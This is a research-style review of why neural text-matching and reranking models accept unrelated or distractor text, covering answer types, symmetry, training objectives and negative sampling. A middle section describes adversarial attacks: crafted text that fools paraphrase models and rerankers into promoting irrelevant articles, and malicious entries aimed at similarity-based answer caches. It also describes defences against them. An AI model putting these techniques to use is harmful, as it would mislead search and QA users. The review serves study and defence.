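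Large language models do not need fine-tuning on SQuAD or HotpotQA, so they have less opportunity to learn these datasets' shortcuts. In *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Bhuiya, Schlegel and Winkler (2024) tested several that newer models have since replaced. The researchers changed a detail in a HotpotQA question and had GPT-4 write paragraphs that led to a false answer. One question was who created the 2003 remake of a driving game by Bally Midway. The fake paragraphs described a similar game by Atari and named the creator of its remake, and GPT-4 gave that person's name.

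In one version of the test, every fake paragraph contained a false answer of the right type. In the usual version, only half did, and the others supplied the earlier step in the reasoning. The table gives the fall in F1 in percentage points. Bhuiya and colleagues fine-tuned Longformer, an older kind of transformer, on HotpotQA.

| Model | Usual version | False answer in every fake paragraph |
|---|---|---|
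| Llama-2-13B | 12.0 | 7.7 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 19.7 | 15.6 |
| Llama-2-70B | 14.5 | 10.1 |
| GPT-3.5 | 24.4 | 16.1 |
| Longformer, fine-tuned | 19.9 | 23.7 |

The language models did worse when the fake paragraphs included the earlier step, while the fine-tuned model did worse when there were more false answers of the right type. Bhuiya and colleagues take this as a sign that fine-tuned models rely more on simple matching. The false answers still misled the language models, but the rest of the story also affected their performance.

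Later work has found similar problems in systems that search for text and pass it to a language model. *When Iterative RAG Beats Ideal Evidence* (2026) examines chemistry questions that require several searches. Sometimes the search settles on the wrong family of compounds, such as benzylic compounds when the question is about phenoxyl ones. Accuracy was 30.9% in these cases and 84.8% in the others. Some of this gap may exist because searches go wrong more often on hard questions.

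Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026), in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*, hid a fact among sentences from a novel, along with decoys that gave other values in the same phrasing. GPT-4o found the fact less often as the text grew. Across three models, decoys in the same format as the fact hurt performance most among the several kinds compared. These decoys match the fact in both answer type and wording, so this test cannot separate the two effects either.

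Their mathematical model shows why the number of such decoys matters. If the decoys' scores vary at random with a standard deviation of σ, the correct item's score has to grow roughly as

σ · √(2 log N)

to stay ahead of the best of N decoys. Going from 10 decoys to 10,000 doubles this requirement, from about 2.1σ to 4.3σ. Only decoys that can come close to the correct item's score count towards N. In an all-pairs test, these might be the sentences that have both the right type and similar wording.

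Cross-encoders also have trouble when candidate answers share a type. *Joint Constraint Aggregation for Qualifier-Sensitive Retrieval-Augmented QA* (2026) tests two rerankers on questions whose answer depends on a qualifier, such as a particular time or place. The candidate answers to such a question will usually be of the same type. On the hardest questions in three datasets, the stronger reranker was 35 to 51 percentage points less accurate than the paper's proposed method, but the rerankers had not been trained for this task.

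Developers now also create type-matched distractors for training. *PrismRAG* (2025) has a language model rewrite a relevant passage by changing its names, places and times, so that it no longer answers the question.

### A controlled edit

Changing the place, the word "formed" and the geological topic one at a time in the limestone pair would show which of them the model relies on. The table illustrates how to do this, but no one has published the scores. In every version, the article title in front of the sentence would match the sentence's subject.

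| Change | Question | Sentence | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | where does limestone form? | A glacier cave is a cave formed within the ice of a glacier. | No |
| Type | where does limestone form? | A glacier cave is a cave formed over many summers. | No |
| Wording | where does limestone form? | A glacier cave is a cave found within the ice of a glacier. | No |
| Type and wording | where does limestone form? | A glacier cave is a cave that can last for many summers. | No |
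| General topic | where does limestone form? | A picket line is a line of strikers formed outside a workplace. | No |
| Subject | where does a glacier cave form? | A glacier cave is a cave formed within the ice of a glacier. | Yes |

Comparing raw scores is best, because the sigmoid maps high scores to probabilities close to 1. A fall from 6 to 3 halves the raw score but lowers the probability only from 0.998 to 0.953.

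Suppose the original pair scores 3.0, the type edit lowers this to −1.0, the wording edit to 2.4 and both edits together to −1.2. Removing the place then lowers the score by 4.0 points when "formed" is present and by 3.6 when it is not, while removing "formed" lowers it by at most 0.6. This would support Mussmann and colleagues' explanation. But if the wording edit alone lowered the score to −0.8 and both edits lowered it to −1.5, removing the place would lower the score by 4.0 points with "formed" and by only 0.7 without it. A high score would then require both cues, as in Weissenborn and colleagues' rule.

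The subject edit turns the pair into a true match. If the model's score barely rises, the subject has little effect on it. A high score for the picket-line sentence would mean that a sentence can score high without being about geology.

One pair could not show whether models match answer types instead of answers. A cave is a kind of place, so the type edit does not completely remove the answer type. The gravy pair is even harder to test, because "made from" repeats a word of the question and also indicates that almonds are an ingredient. A proper test would need many pairs, several training runs, and harmless edits for comparison, such as replacing "cave" with "cavity". The comparison is needed because researchers would be choosing pairs with unusually high scores, which almost any edit is likely to lower somewhat.

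### Type matching as part of answering

Checking the answer type is also a sensible step in answering a question, and designers of question-answering systems have long built it in on purpose. *Ranking suspected answers to natural language questions using predictive annotation* describes an early system that links "where" to places, "who" to people and "how long" to durations. The ten short passages it retrieves often contain more than 30 or 40 possible answers, which it then ranks. The survey *Mining Meaning from Wikipedia* (2008) covers a system that answers "Who is Tom Cruise married to?" by finding the people in an article and ranking them, partly by how many words the surrounding sentence shares with the question.

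Newer systems that query databases of facts also use answer types. The system in *Knowledge Graph Question Answering using Graph-Pattern Isomorphism* (2021) discards answers of the wrong type before ranking the rest. *SAGA* (2026) first uses a language model to identify the expected type, then uses that type to guide the later steps.

All these systems use answer type to narrow the candidates and other evidence to choose among them. Whether type is enough by itself depends on the number of candidates. A WikiQA question has about ten candidate sentences. If one of them is the answer and one in twenty of the others has the right type by chance, accepting every sentence of the right type gives a precision of about 70%. With all 29,258 sentences as candidates, the same rule accepts about 1,460 wrong sentences for each correct one, and precision falls below 0.1%.

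Recognising the type can also take some understanding. Yang and colleagues give the example "How long was I Love Lucy on the air?" The correct sentence says the series ran from October 15, 1951, to May 6, 1957. It never states a duration, and the best model they tested failed to rank it first. To accept it, a model has to recognise that two dates can answer a "how long" question.

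## The view that the scoring method is at fault

The explanations based on missing pairs, shared words and answer types all concern what a model learns from its training data, but the errors may also come from how the model turns two texts into a score. A cross-encoder scores each pair separately and can give it any number. It has no built-in distance measure to keep unrelated texts apart, and its score can change when the texts swap places. With the original QQP data, a bi-encoder does far better than a cross-encoder on all pairs, which supports this view. But most of the gap disappears when the training data include random unrelated pairs, and on WikiQA the two designs have almost the same average precision.

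### What a cosine guarantees

In the bi-encoder that Mussmann and colleagues used, the probability of a match depends only on the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The order of the texts therefore cannot matter, and a text paired with itself always has the highest possible cosine, 1. Angles also obey the triangle inequality:

angle(A, C) ≤ angle(A, B) + angle(B, C)

If A and B have a cosine of 0.95, and so do B and C, each angle is about 18 degrees. The angle between A and C is then at most 36 degrees, so their cosine is at least 0.80. A cross-encoder has no such constraint, so it can accept A with B and B with C but give A and C a score near zero. It can also accept A with B but reject B with A.

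A cosine does not force unrelated texts to score low, however. An encoder could give every text nearly the same vector, so training still has to spread the vectors out. Mussmann and colleagues found that the cosines were often very close to 1 before they rescaled them. They hypothesise that the cosine helps a model generalise from the pairs it has seen to unrelated questions, but they did not test this separately.

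### The two designs on equal data

Mussmann and colleagues trained a BERT-based bi-encoder and a BERT-based cross-encoder on the same sets of QQP pairs. The stratified set has random non-matches and the same numbers as the uncertainty sampling set. The table gives results on all pairs of test questions.

| Training data | Average precision: bi-encoder | Average precision: cross-encoder | Precision at 20% recall: bi-encoder | Precision at 20% recall: cross-encoder |
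|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 15.4% | 2.4% | 29.3% | 3.0% |
| Static retrieval | 25.1% | 1.9% | 49.2% | 4.6% |
| Stratified | 19.0% | 16.4% | 35.1% | 29.0% |
| Uncertainty sampling | 32.5% | 8.9% | 60.2% | 23.6% |

The bi-encoder does better in every row, but the margin varies widely. At 20% recall, the stratified data reduced the cross-encoder's false positives from about 280,000 to about 21,000, as many as the bi-encoder had with the original data. At this threshold, training the cross-encoder with random negatives helped about as much as replacing it with a bi-encoder.

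The two designs also benefit from different negatives. The lookalike pairs from static retrieval helped the bi-encoder more than random pairs did but did not improve the cross-encoder. The bi-encoder may already reject most ordinary unrelated pairs and learn more from lookalikes, while the cross-encoder needs ordinary unrelated pairs in its training data. Static retrieval found only about a fifth as many matches as the stratified set contains, so the comparison is not quite fair. But the cross-encoder also did worse with the uncertainty-sampling set, which has as many matches as the stratified set.

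Another possible cause of that result is that uncertainty sampling selected pairs that were difficult for the bi-encoder, and these may not include many of the cross-encoder's mistakes. Selecting the pairs with the cross-encoder would be a fairer test, but it would be very slow.

On WikiQA, with the original data, the bi-encoder had an average precision of 2.2% and the cross-encoder 2.4%. At 20% recall, the cross-encoder was clearly better, with a precision of 6.5% compared with 0.7% for the bi-encoder. The cross-encoder returned about 840 wrong sentences at that recall and the bi-encoder about 8,300, so scoring by cosine did not prevent false positives here.

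Cosine similarity is perhaps less suited to judging whether a sentence answers a question than whether two sentences have the same meaning. The question about who wrote Second Corinthians has to be close to the sentence that names the authors, but not to the article's other sentences, even though they are on the same subject. The bi-encoder can learn this to some extent, since its average precision rose to 20.1% with actively collected data. Mussmann and colleagues report no cross-encoder results for the other WikiQA training sets, so it is unclear whether a cross-encoder would have improved as much.

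Cross-encoders usually do better than bi-encoders when a search system has already removed most of the unrelated candidates. *Generalistic or Specific Embeddings, Which is Better?* (2026) tests this in a search for clinical codes, where reranking with a cross-encoder raised F1 by 0.350 on one dataset and 0.173 on another. On the second dataset, the bi-encoder came within three percentage points of the cross-encoder when the top ten results counted, so it usually found the right code but did not put it first. This is compatible with the QQP result, because reading both texts together helps to separate similar candidates, which is a different problem from rejecting billions of unrelated pairs.

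### Sentence order and identical questions

Chen and colleagues tested whether cross-encoders treat duplication as a symmetric relation. They fine-tuned BERT on several datasets, including a collection of tweets that link to the same web page, and reversed the two sentences of each pair. They also paired each sentence with itself and checked how often its partner in the dataset scored higher than the sentence itself.

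| Training and test data | Label changed by reversing the order | Identical pairs rejected | Paraphrases scored above the identical pair | Non-paraphrases scored above the identical pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QQP | 3.70% | 2.40% | 30.51% | 0.97% |
| Trained on QQP, tested on PAWS | 2.66% | 7.36% | 41.88% | 43.21% |
| QQP and PAWS together | 4.0% | 0.54% | 21.27% | 0.41% |
| MRPC | 8.46% | 0% | 4.18% | 0% |
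| Tweets | 7.08% | 0% | 1.76% | 0.03% |

A bag-of-words model that compares texts by cosine similarity made no errors on the first two tests, which its design guarantees. RoBERTa changed its label for about 4.7% of the QQP pairs when the two questions were swapped, but rejected fewer than 1% of identical pairs.

The last two columns show that the model's scores do not measure closeness of meaning, but they do not show how often unrelated questions get high scores. Chen and colleagues write that a model may score "randomly-selected sentences" above identical ones, but their random pairs come from the labelled datasets. On QQP, most of the partners that scored above the identical question were true duplicates (30.51% of paraphrases did so, compared with 0.97% of non-paraphrases). Even the non-paraphrases in QQP are mostly similar questions that were not duplicates.

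If a real duplicate scored slightly higher than an identical question, it would also do little harm in practice, because a system should accept both. Chen and colleagues add that some definitions of a paraphrase require different wording and so exclude identical sentences, but they argue that a model meant to recognise equal meaning should still accept them.

Training data explain part of these failures. When Chen and colleagues added identical pairs to the QQP training set, BERT accepted every identical pair. Adding a reversed copy of each pair roughly halved the number of labels that changed when the two texts were swapped. Encoding the texts separately is not enough to prevent such errors. The Siamese LSTM of Zhang, Bai and colleagues encodes them separately, yet it rejected about one in ten identical pairs. Its comparison network, unlike a cosine, does not guarantee a high score for two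 equal vectors.

Kumar and Joshi (2022), in *Striking a Balance*, tried to train symmetry into a cross-encoder. Their BERT model had already seen every training pair in both orders, yet it gave different labels to 3.4% of QQP test pairs when the order changed. They added a term to the training penalty for disagreement between the two orders:

penalty = CE(A, B) + CE(B, A) + λ · D(p_AB, p_BA)

CE is the usual cross-entropy, D measures how far apart the two predicted distributions are, and λ sets the weight of D. They raised λ from 0 to 100 during training, so that the model first learned to classify pairs and then to be consistent. One choice of D reduced the share of changed labels to 0.7%, with an accuracy of 87.1%, and another reduced it to 1.1%, with an accuracy of 89.7%. Accuracy without the extra term was 89.5%. Making the model symmetric did not make it noticeably more accurate, since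 it can be wrong in both orders.

The pairs whose labels change also look different from the errors on unrelated questions. An evaluator examined 30 of these pairs from QQP and found that 17 differed in an added detail, a pronoun or both. In the other 13, the two questions asked for different answers or types of answer, often with added details as well. One would expect these kinds of differences in borderline pairs.

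Averaging the scores from both orders is a simpler way to make a cross-encoder symmetric. An unrelated pair that scores 0.98 in one order and 0.10 in the other would get 0.54 and fall below a strict threshold. Kumar and Joshi object that averaging masks a model's mistakes without correcting them, and a pair that scores high in both orders would still pass the threshold. Mussmann and colleagues do not report scores for their false positives in reversed order, so it is unclear how many of them averaging would remove.

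Symmetry is also the wrong goal for answer selection, because a sentence can answer a question but the question does not answer the sentence. Kumar and Joshi fine-tuned consistency-trained models to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. BERT's accuracy was 71.2% or 74.5% with the consistency training, depending on D, and 87.9% without it.

Language models can be sensitive to order too. In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) asked two OpenAI models from 2024, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini, whether pairs of sentences from MRPC were equivalent. Swapping the sentences lowered GPT-4o's F1 from 0.74 to 0.72 and left GPT-4o mini's at 0.67. These figures do not show how many answers changed, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out in F1.

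### Training on one pair at a time

Binary cross-entropy also treats each training pair separately, with no additional penalty for ranking a non-match above a true match. Other training objectives compare candidates directly. The hinge loss, for example, penalises the model unless a relevant text scores at least one point higher than an irrelevant one:

penalty = max(0, 1 − (s₊ − s₋))

*Building Better Encoder-only Cross-Encoders* (Morand, Vast and colleagues, 2026) compared six training objectives on nine pretrained models, with three runs for each combination, all on MS MARCO, a large dataset of search queries and passages. Cross-entropy had the worst average rank, 5.59 out of six, and was significantly worse than every other objective. The best objective, with an average rank of 1.57, compares one relevant passage with several others at once.

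Part of that difference is due to the negatives, because the best objective used harder ones. Comparing hinge loss with cross-entropy is cleaner, since both used the same queries and passages. One of the newer pretrained models scored 0.452 with hinge loss and 0.313 with cross-entropy on a standard measure of how well the top ten results are ordered. The test used news articles, a kind of text that was not in the training data. After further experiments with matched negatives, Morand and colleagues concluded that the quality of the negatives matters at least as much as the objective.

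Better ordering for each query does not necessarily mean fewer confident false positives across all pairs. The hinge loss depends only on the difference between two scores for the same query. If a model adds 5 to every score for one query, the differences and the penalty stay the same, but all the candidates for that query may pass a fixed threshold, even if the question has no duplicate. The average precision in the QQP test ranks the pairs from all questions in a single list, so scores must be comparable between questions. Morand and colleagues measured only the order within each query, among the 1,000 passages that a first search had found.

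These cross-encoders all score each pair separately when in use, whatever their training objective. Some newer systems instead have a language model rank the candidates together as a list.

### Unrelated text made to match

Song and colleagues generated unrelated texts for QQP that were designed to score high. The RoBERTa cross-encoder accepted them as paraphrases with about 97% confidence on average. The search for these texts required full access to the model.

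They also tested bi-encoders and poly-encoders on choosing a reply in a dialogue from 20 candidates. A poly-encoder is a related design in which the vector for one text determines how much weight each word of the other receives. The crafted text succeeded against these two types if it ranked first, and against the paraphrase models if the score was above 0.5.

| Model | Task | Success, any text | Success, fairly fluent text |
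|---|---|---|---|
| BERT cross-encoder | Paraphrases (MRPC) | 97.8% | 98.6% |
| RoBERTa cross-encoder | Duplicate questions (QQP) | 97.3% | 88.8% |
| Bi-encoder | Dialogue replies | 99.8% | 86.0% |
| Poly-encoder | Dialogue replies | 99.4% | 86.6% |

Comparing separate vectors therefore does not prevent such errors. This bi-encoder uses a dot product, which has no upper limit. The crafted replies scored 23.8 on average, compared with 17.1 for the correct ones. A cosine would cap the score at 1, but an unrelated text could still score very close to that.

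Crafted text can also raise the rank of irrelevant documents in a search system that uses a cross-encoder to rerank results. Song and colleagues inserted such text into irrelevant news articles that the system had ranked between 900th and 1,000th. About half of the articles moved into the top ten. When the inserted text had to be fairly fluent, 12% did.

Whether a text crafted to fool one model also fools another seems to depend more on the pretrained model than on the scoring method. Of the texts made for the bi-encoder, 77.4% also fooled the poly-encoder, and 71.3% of those made for the poly-encoder fooled the bi-encoder. Both encoders had the same pretrained transformer. None of the texts made for BERT fooled RoBERTa. However, bi-encoders and poly-encoders are closely related, and Song and colleagues did not test whether texts made for a cross-encoder also fool a bi-encoder.

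### Defences against crafted text

Song and colleagues tried filtering out text with high perplexity, which is text that a language model predicts poorly. On QQP, a threshold that removed 90% of the unrestricted texts, which were nonsense, removed almost no real questions. But to remove 90% of the more fluent texts, the filter also had to discard 20.5% of real questions on QQP and 94.9% of real sentences on MRPC. They suggested two other defences, training a detector and training the model on crafted examples, but tested neither. Training on crafted examples would be slow because it requires a new search for every training example.

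Chen, He and colleagues (2023) later did train detectors. In *Defense of Adversarial Ranking Attack in Text Retrieval*, they built a benchmark of about 164,000 documents that three methods had altered to rank higher. Trained classifiers detected the kinds of manipulation in their training data very well but other kinds poorly. A perplexity filter tuned on one kind was 76.0% accurate on that kind and 50.4% on the most fluent kind, where guessing gives 50%. Letting a classifier see the search query raised its accuracy, but it then learned to recognise relevance and discarded relevant documents as suspicious.

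*RobustMask* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead changes how the model scores a document. It hides random words in many copies of the document and combines the results, since few of the altered words will remain visible in any one copy. This reduced the success rate of one word-replacement attack from 57.4% to 16.7% and lowered ranking quality by 1% to 2%. For more than 20% of the candidates in the top ten, the method can also mathematically guarantee the ranking against changes to as much as 30% of a document's words. Such a guarantee does not cover texts written entirely from scratch, like those for QQP.

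Much of the recent work concerns answer caches that match questions by their vectors. *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026) argues that these systems face a basic trade-off, because vectors that recognise more rephrased questions also make false matches easier to produce. In *Similarity Is Not Validity*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) argue that turning a question into a vector can lose the detail that decides whether a stored answer still applies. No comparison of the vectors can then recover it. A cross-encoder avoids this particular limitation because it reads both texts in full.

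Their defence examines the wording of the stored question. It rejects a match if deleting part of that question brings it closer to the new one and the deleted part seems to have influenced the stored answer. The defence blocked 82.0% to 98.2% of malicious entries while rejecting 5% of valid ones. It would probably do little against natural errors, because it relies on the malicious question being a rephrasing of the target with something added.

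*LaCache* (2026) offers a proof that its defence detects false matches whose answers differ clearly from the correct one. The proof assumes that the vectors of rephrased questions are close together and those of unrelated questions are far apart, which *LaCache* checks on 500 rephrased and 500 random pairs of search queries. Even if none of the random pairs had close vectors, the true rate of close pairs could be as high as about 0.6%. The best cross-encoder on QQP accepted one wrong pair in 35,000, and a sample of 500 would almost certainly miss errors that rare.

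### Crafted texts and natural errors

Success rates for crafted text don't predict errors on natural questions well, because the search tries wordings that no one would write and keeps the ones that work best. Both designs were nearly always vulnerable to crafted text, but on natural questions the cross-encoder trained on the original QQP data accepted about 13 times as many wrong pairs as the bi-encoder.

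The defences do not transfer well either. The question about 2,000-rupee notes is an ordinary question, so a filter for strange text is unlikely to remove it. A guarantee that editing a document will not change a ranking does not help if the ranking is already wrong.

Crafted texts did not transfer from BERT to RoBERTa, which suggests a test for natural errors. Researchers could take one cross-encoder's false positives and score them with other cross-encoders and with bi-encoders built on the same transformers, all trained on the same pairs. If only models with the same pretrained transformer accept them, the errors probably come from how that transformer represents text. If all the cross-encoders accept them and the bi-encoders do not, the scoring method is the more likely cause. If all the models accept them, that would point to the training data. Mussmann and colleagues report each model's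 precision but not how many of its false positives the other models also accept.

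## Whether to train on better negatives or depend on negatives less

The negatives in QQP are too narrow, and researchers disagree about how to respond. Mussmann and colleagues use active learning to collect more informative negatives. In *GAPX*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2022) argue that any set of negatives covers only some of the ways two texts can differ in meaning, so a model should depend less on its negatives when a pair looks unfamiliar. Both approaches worked in their own tests, which measure different things. GAPX trains models on one curated dataset and tests them on another, while the active-learning study scores all pairs from a single source.

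### Separate models for matches and non-matches

Each dataset that Zhou and colleagues used has its own kind of negative. In QQP they are mostly questions on related topics, in PAWS they come from swapping words, and in WMT, a collection of rated machine translations, they are bad translations. A classifier trained on one of these datasets may learn to recognise that dataset's kind of negative and little else. Zhou and colleagues expected that what a model learns from paraphrases would carry over better.

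An ordinary classifier cannot train on paraphrases alone, because it could get a perfect score by accepting everything. Zhou and colleagues therefore used models that generate text. They fine-tuned two copies of BART, a transformer that reads one text and writes another, to predict the second sentence of a pair from the first, word by word. One copy saw only matching pairs and the other only non-matching pairs. Accepting everything is not an option for a generator, because its probabilities for all possible sentences have to add up to 1. The score of a pair is the difference between the two log-likelihoods:

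S = log P(s₂ | s₁, match) − log P(s₂ | s₁, no match)

By Bayes' rule, this is the log-odds of a match, apart from a term for how common matches are. Zhou and colleagues treat that term as a constant and leave it out. They also average over words and over both directions, predicting each sentence from the other, so the order of the sentences doesn't matter.

The positive model can also work alone, with a fixed threshold for its log-likelihood. In one QQP example, the words that counted most against a match were "register", "marriage" and "national", which are unlikely in a paraphrase of the first question. The model might reject "How do I solve puberty problem?" as a paraphrase of the question about seasonal affective disorder for the same reason, without having seen any unrelated pairs in training. However, a fixed threshold may also reject a true duplicate that contains a misspelling or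 a rare name, because such words are hard to predict from any question and lower the score. The negative model should also assign those words low probability, so subtracting its log-likelihood would cancel much of the effect.

A version called GAP decides for each pair how much weight to give the negative model:

S = ℓ₊ − (1 − λ)·ℓ₋ + λC

Here ℓ₊ and ℓ₋ are the average log-likelihoods per word under the positive and negative models, C is a constant, and λ runs from 0 for a familiar pair to 1 for a very unfamiliar one. (Zhou and colleagues print the last term with a minus sign, but their values of C work only with a plus sign.) Suppose ℓ₊ is −2.5, ℓ₋ is −2.2 and C is 3. If λ is 0, the score is −0.3 and GAP rejects the pair. If λ is 0.9, the negative model has little weight, so the score rises to 0.42 and GAP accepts the pair.

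To set λ, Zhou and colleagues trained a third copy of BART to generate whole training pairs, matching or not. Its perplexity on a new pair measures how surprising the pair is. They fitted a Weibull distribution, which suits skewed data, to the perplexities of held-back pairs from the same dataset. λ is the share of that distribution below the new pair's perplexity, so a λ of 0.9 means the pair is more surprising than 90% of pairs from that dataset. The full system, GAPX, adds a RoBERTa cross-encoder that classifies every pair with a λ below 0.9, and GAP classifies the rest.

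### Results within and between datasets

Zhou and colleagues trained models on QQP, PAWS or PIT (a dataset of paired tweets) and tested them on the other datasets and on WMT. The table gives macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for matches and non-matches.

| Model | Average of seven dataset shifts | Trained on QQP, tested on PAWS | Trained and tested on QQP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART classifier | 56.2% | 43.2% | 82.6% |
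| RoBERTa classifier | 52.6% | 35.1% | 84.4% |
| Positive and negative models | 52.9% | 52.6% | 79.0% |
| Positive model only | 69.7% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GAP | 70.0% | 68.4% | 68.8% |
| GAPX | 67.7% | 52.3% | 84.4% |

The best evidence for their claim comes from comparing the positive model alone with the two models together, because only the negative model differs. Adding it lowered the average across datasets by 17 points but raised the result on QQP by 14. What the model learned from negatives therefore helped on its own dataset and hurt on most others.

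Training on negatives still helped when models were trained on QQP and tested on PIT, or the reverse. Zhou and colleagues leave this case out of the seven shifts because the datasets are so similar, with both taking their pairs from similar topics on social platforms. The BART classifier scored 68.6% and the positive model 62.2% from QQP to PIT, and 72.4% and 65.2% from PIT to QQP. The negatives did not become harmful on text from a new source as long as people had chosen them in a similar way.

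Part of the positive model's advantage in F1 comes from where the threshold lies. The area under the ROC curve, the chance that a random match scores higher than a random non-match, does not depend on a threshold. By this measure the positive model averaged 78.7% across the seven shifts and RoBERTa 70.1%, so a gap of 17 points in F1 shrinks to about nine. When trained on PAWS and tested on QQP, RoBERTa ranked the pairs slightly better than the positive model (77.4% compared with 76.7%), although its F1 was ten points lower. Zhou and colleagues also gave GAP and GAPX some help by setting C by hand to suit the test data (1 for PAWS, 3 for ordinary text and 5 for tweets).

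Zhou and colleagues used only 10,000 QQP training pairs, to match the size of the other datasets, and did not report how much results varied between training runs. More data would probably have improved the classifiers on QQP, but not necessarily on PAWS, where BERT models trained on all of QQP also fail.

### Recognising unfamiliar pairs

GAPX works only if λ is high for the pairs on which the cross-encoder is unreliable. After training on QQP, λ was often too low for such pairs in PAWS. GAPX scored 16 points lower than GAP there, and the two systems differ only on pairs that GAPX classifies as familiar and passes to RoBERTa. PAWS pairs consist of ordinary words in a plausible order, so a model trained on Quora questions may not assign them a low probability.

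The alternatives did worse. Zhou and colleagues replaced perplexity with four measures computed from the RoBERTa classifier and compared the average F1 across the seven shifts:

| Measure of unfamiliarity | Seven shifts | Same or similar dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 67.7% | 78.1% |
| Energy score, from the classifier's raw outputs | 60.6% | 80.3% |
| Highest class probability | 55.3% | 80.8% |
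| Distance from the average training pair of each class | 55.2% | 79.4% |
| Similarity to the closest known pair | 52.7% | 79.2% |

Perplexity had the lowest score on familiar data, so it probably sends some pairs to GAP that RoBERTa would have handled better. The highest class probability is a poor choice for detecting confident false positives, because it marks a pair as unfamiliar only when the classifier is unsure.

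Perplexity has a better chance of catching them. The third BART model was trained on pairs on related topics, so it should give a high perplexity to a question about the year 10000 paired with one about Indian banknotes. But the measure averages over all the words of both questions, and two short, common questions may have a low perplexity even if they are unrelated. Zhou and colleagues did not test it on such pairs.

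### Random, in-batch and mined negatives in search

Developers of search models have faced the same choice of negatives for years, and most have settled on a mixture. *Remining Hard Negatives for Generative Pseudo Labeled Domain Adaptation* (2025) describes two early methods. In 2020, Karpukhin and colleagues took hard negatives from the top results of BM25, a standard word-matching formula, and kept them fixed throughout training. Negatives chosen this way tend to be passages that repeat the query's words. Later that year, the ANCE system took its negatives from the top results of the model being trained and refreshed them as the model changed.

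*Embedding-based Retrieval in Facebook Search* (2020) is the most informative study of the proportion of hard negatives to use. It describes a bi-encoder for finding people, groups and events. With random negatives, the model learned to find people with the right name but often could not tell which of them the user meant, because a random person nearly always has a different name. Using the most similar of the other results in each training batch as negatives raised recall by 8.38% for people, 7% for groups and 5.33% for events. More than two such negatives per match made the model worse.

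Facebook's engineers then searched the whole collection for harder negatives. Models trained only on these did no better than models trained only on random ones. The models trained on hard negatives gave more weight to features such as social connections and became worse at matching text, the reverse of the original problem. Negatives ranked between 101st and 500th worked better than the top-ranked ones. Mixing in random negatives also helped, and recall kept rising until there were 100 random negatives for every hard one. The engineers' explanation, which is close to Mussmann and colleagues' view, is that a search model has to deal with every item in the collection, and most of them are very easy negatives.

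Recent recipes use far fewer random negatives than 100 to 1:

- *Fantastic (small) Retrievers and How to Train Them* (2025) uses 30% random documents, 35% from BM25 and takes the rest from a stronger embedding model. With random negatives alone, the task soon becomes trivial and the model stops learning.
- *Supervised Fine-Tuning or Contrastive Learning?* (2025) trains rerankers on equal numbers of random and mined negatives.
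- *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025) combines other items from the batch with posts that a member saw and ignored.
- *Beyond Recall Saturation* (2026), on legal search, uses about 50% hard, 30% medium and 20% easy negatives, because training on the hardest alone was unstable. Even the easy ones are documents that a search returned.

Direct comparisons of random and mined negatives have given conflicting results. In *When Hard Negatives Hurt*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained the same small bi-encoder with either 15 random or 15 BM25 negatives per query. On four benchmarks, the BM25 negatives led to better ordering in the top ten (64.7 versus 62.8 out of 100), but the random ones brought slightly more of the relevant passages into the top ten (72.7% versus 71.7%). In *CA-HNM* (2026), random negatives led on most or all measures in two combinations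 of model and training objective. In *HNR-DAC* (2026), mined negatives raised the share of queries with a correct first result by 26 to 30 percentage points.

Much of the disagreement probably comes from differences in what the models have to reject in the test. *HNR-DAC* looks for the paragraph that bears on a claim within a single scientific paper. Its "random" negatives are other paragraphs of the same paper, so neither training set contains unrelated text, and the model does not have to reject any in the test. The Facebook model had to search everything. *MeVer at CheckThat! 2026* (2026) found a weak version of the same trade-off when matching posts to scientific sources. More in-batch negatives slightly improved recall, and more hard negatives improved the very top of the ranking.

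*Are all negatives created equal in contrastive instance discrimination?* (2020), an older study of images, supports the opposite view. It found that the hardest 5% of negatives were sufficient for training. But those were the hardest negatives for each image in a large pool, so they could include any kind of image that the model confused with it. Choosing negatives this way is closer to active learning than to using a fixed set of near misses.

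Experiments with negatives written by language models give some support to Zhou and colleagues' suspicion that models learn where negatives come from. When Zhang, Li and colleagues trained only on generated negatives, the average score fell from 64.7 to 1.7. The generated texts had a recognisable style, so the model could reject them without judging relevance. Adding three generated negatives to 15 mined ones lowered scores on three of the four benchmarks. The researchers reached an average of 66.6 by making each generated text fail exactly one requirement of the query, such as the right year, and by adding a training term that kept the scores of generated and mined negatives from being recognisably different.

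Natural text can have a similar flaw. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) found that the relevant passages in MS MARCO are more predictable to a language model than the rest of the collection. Bi-encoders fine-tuned on this dataset shifted towards text written by language models, which is also more predictable. Choosing negatives that match the relevant passages in such properties reduced the bias, so better negatives can reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut once someone has identified it.

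### Mined negatives that are really matches

Searching for harder negatives also turns up unlabelled matches, like the unmarked duplicates in QQP, and it turns up more of them as the model improves. Annotators usually judge only a few passages per query, often those that an earlier search system returned, and training treats the rest as negatives. *ARHN* (2026) calls the relevant passages among the rest "false negatives".

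Morand and colleagues saw the effect of such false negatives on cross-encoders. Their best training objective compares one relevant passage with seven others. It scored highest of all the objectives tested when the seven came from the top 500 search results, but lowest when they came from the top 50. The researchers attribute the low scores to unlabelled matches near the top. Such matches would also explain why Facebook's engineers did best with negatives from further down the results.

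Most filters compare each candidate with the known match. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026) describes the NV-Retriever method, which keeps a candidate only if its similarity to the query is below 95% of the known match's. If the match has a similarity of 0.80, the cut-off is 0.76. In *Align Then Adapt* (2026), a filter of this kind worked better than using either unfiltered top results or random documents as negatives. *Yuanbao-Reranker* (2026) uses a stronger "teacher" model and drops any candidate that the teacher scores within one point of the match. From the rest, ranked from hardest to easiest, it takes the first candidate, one a quarter of the way down and one in the middle.

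Other methods judge relevance more directly. *WebFAQ 2.0* (2026) describes a shift from checking mined negatives with cross-encoders to having language models decide whether each one is relevant. *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025) uses language models to relabel the false negatives in existing training data. On two of the datasets, existing rerankers identified only 52.5% to 63.8% of the false negatives, perhaps because these rerankers had been trained on the same faulty labels.

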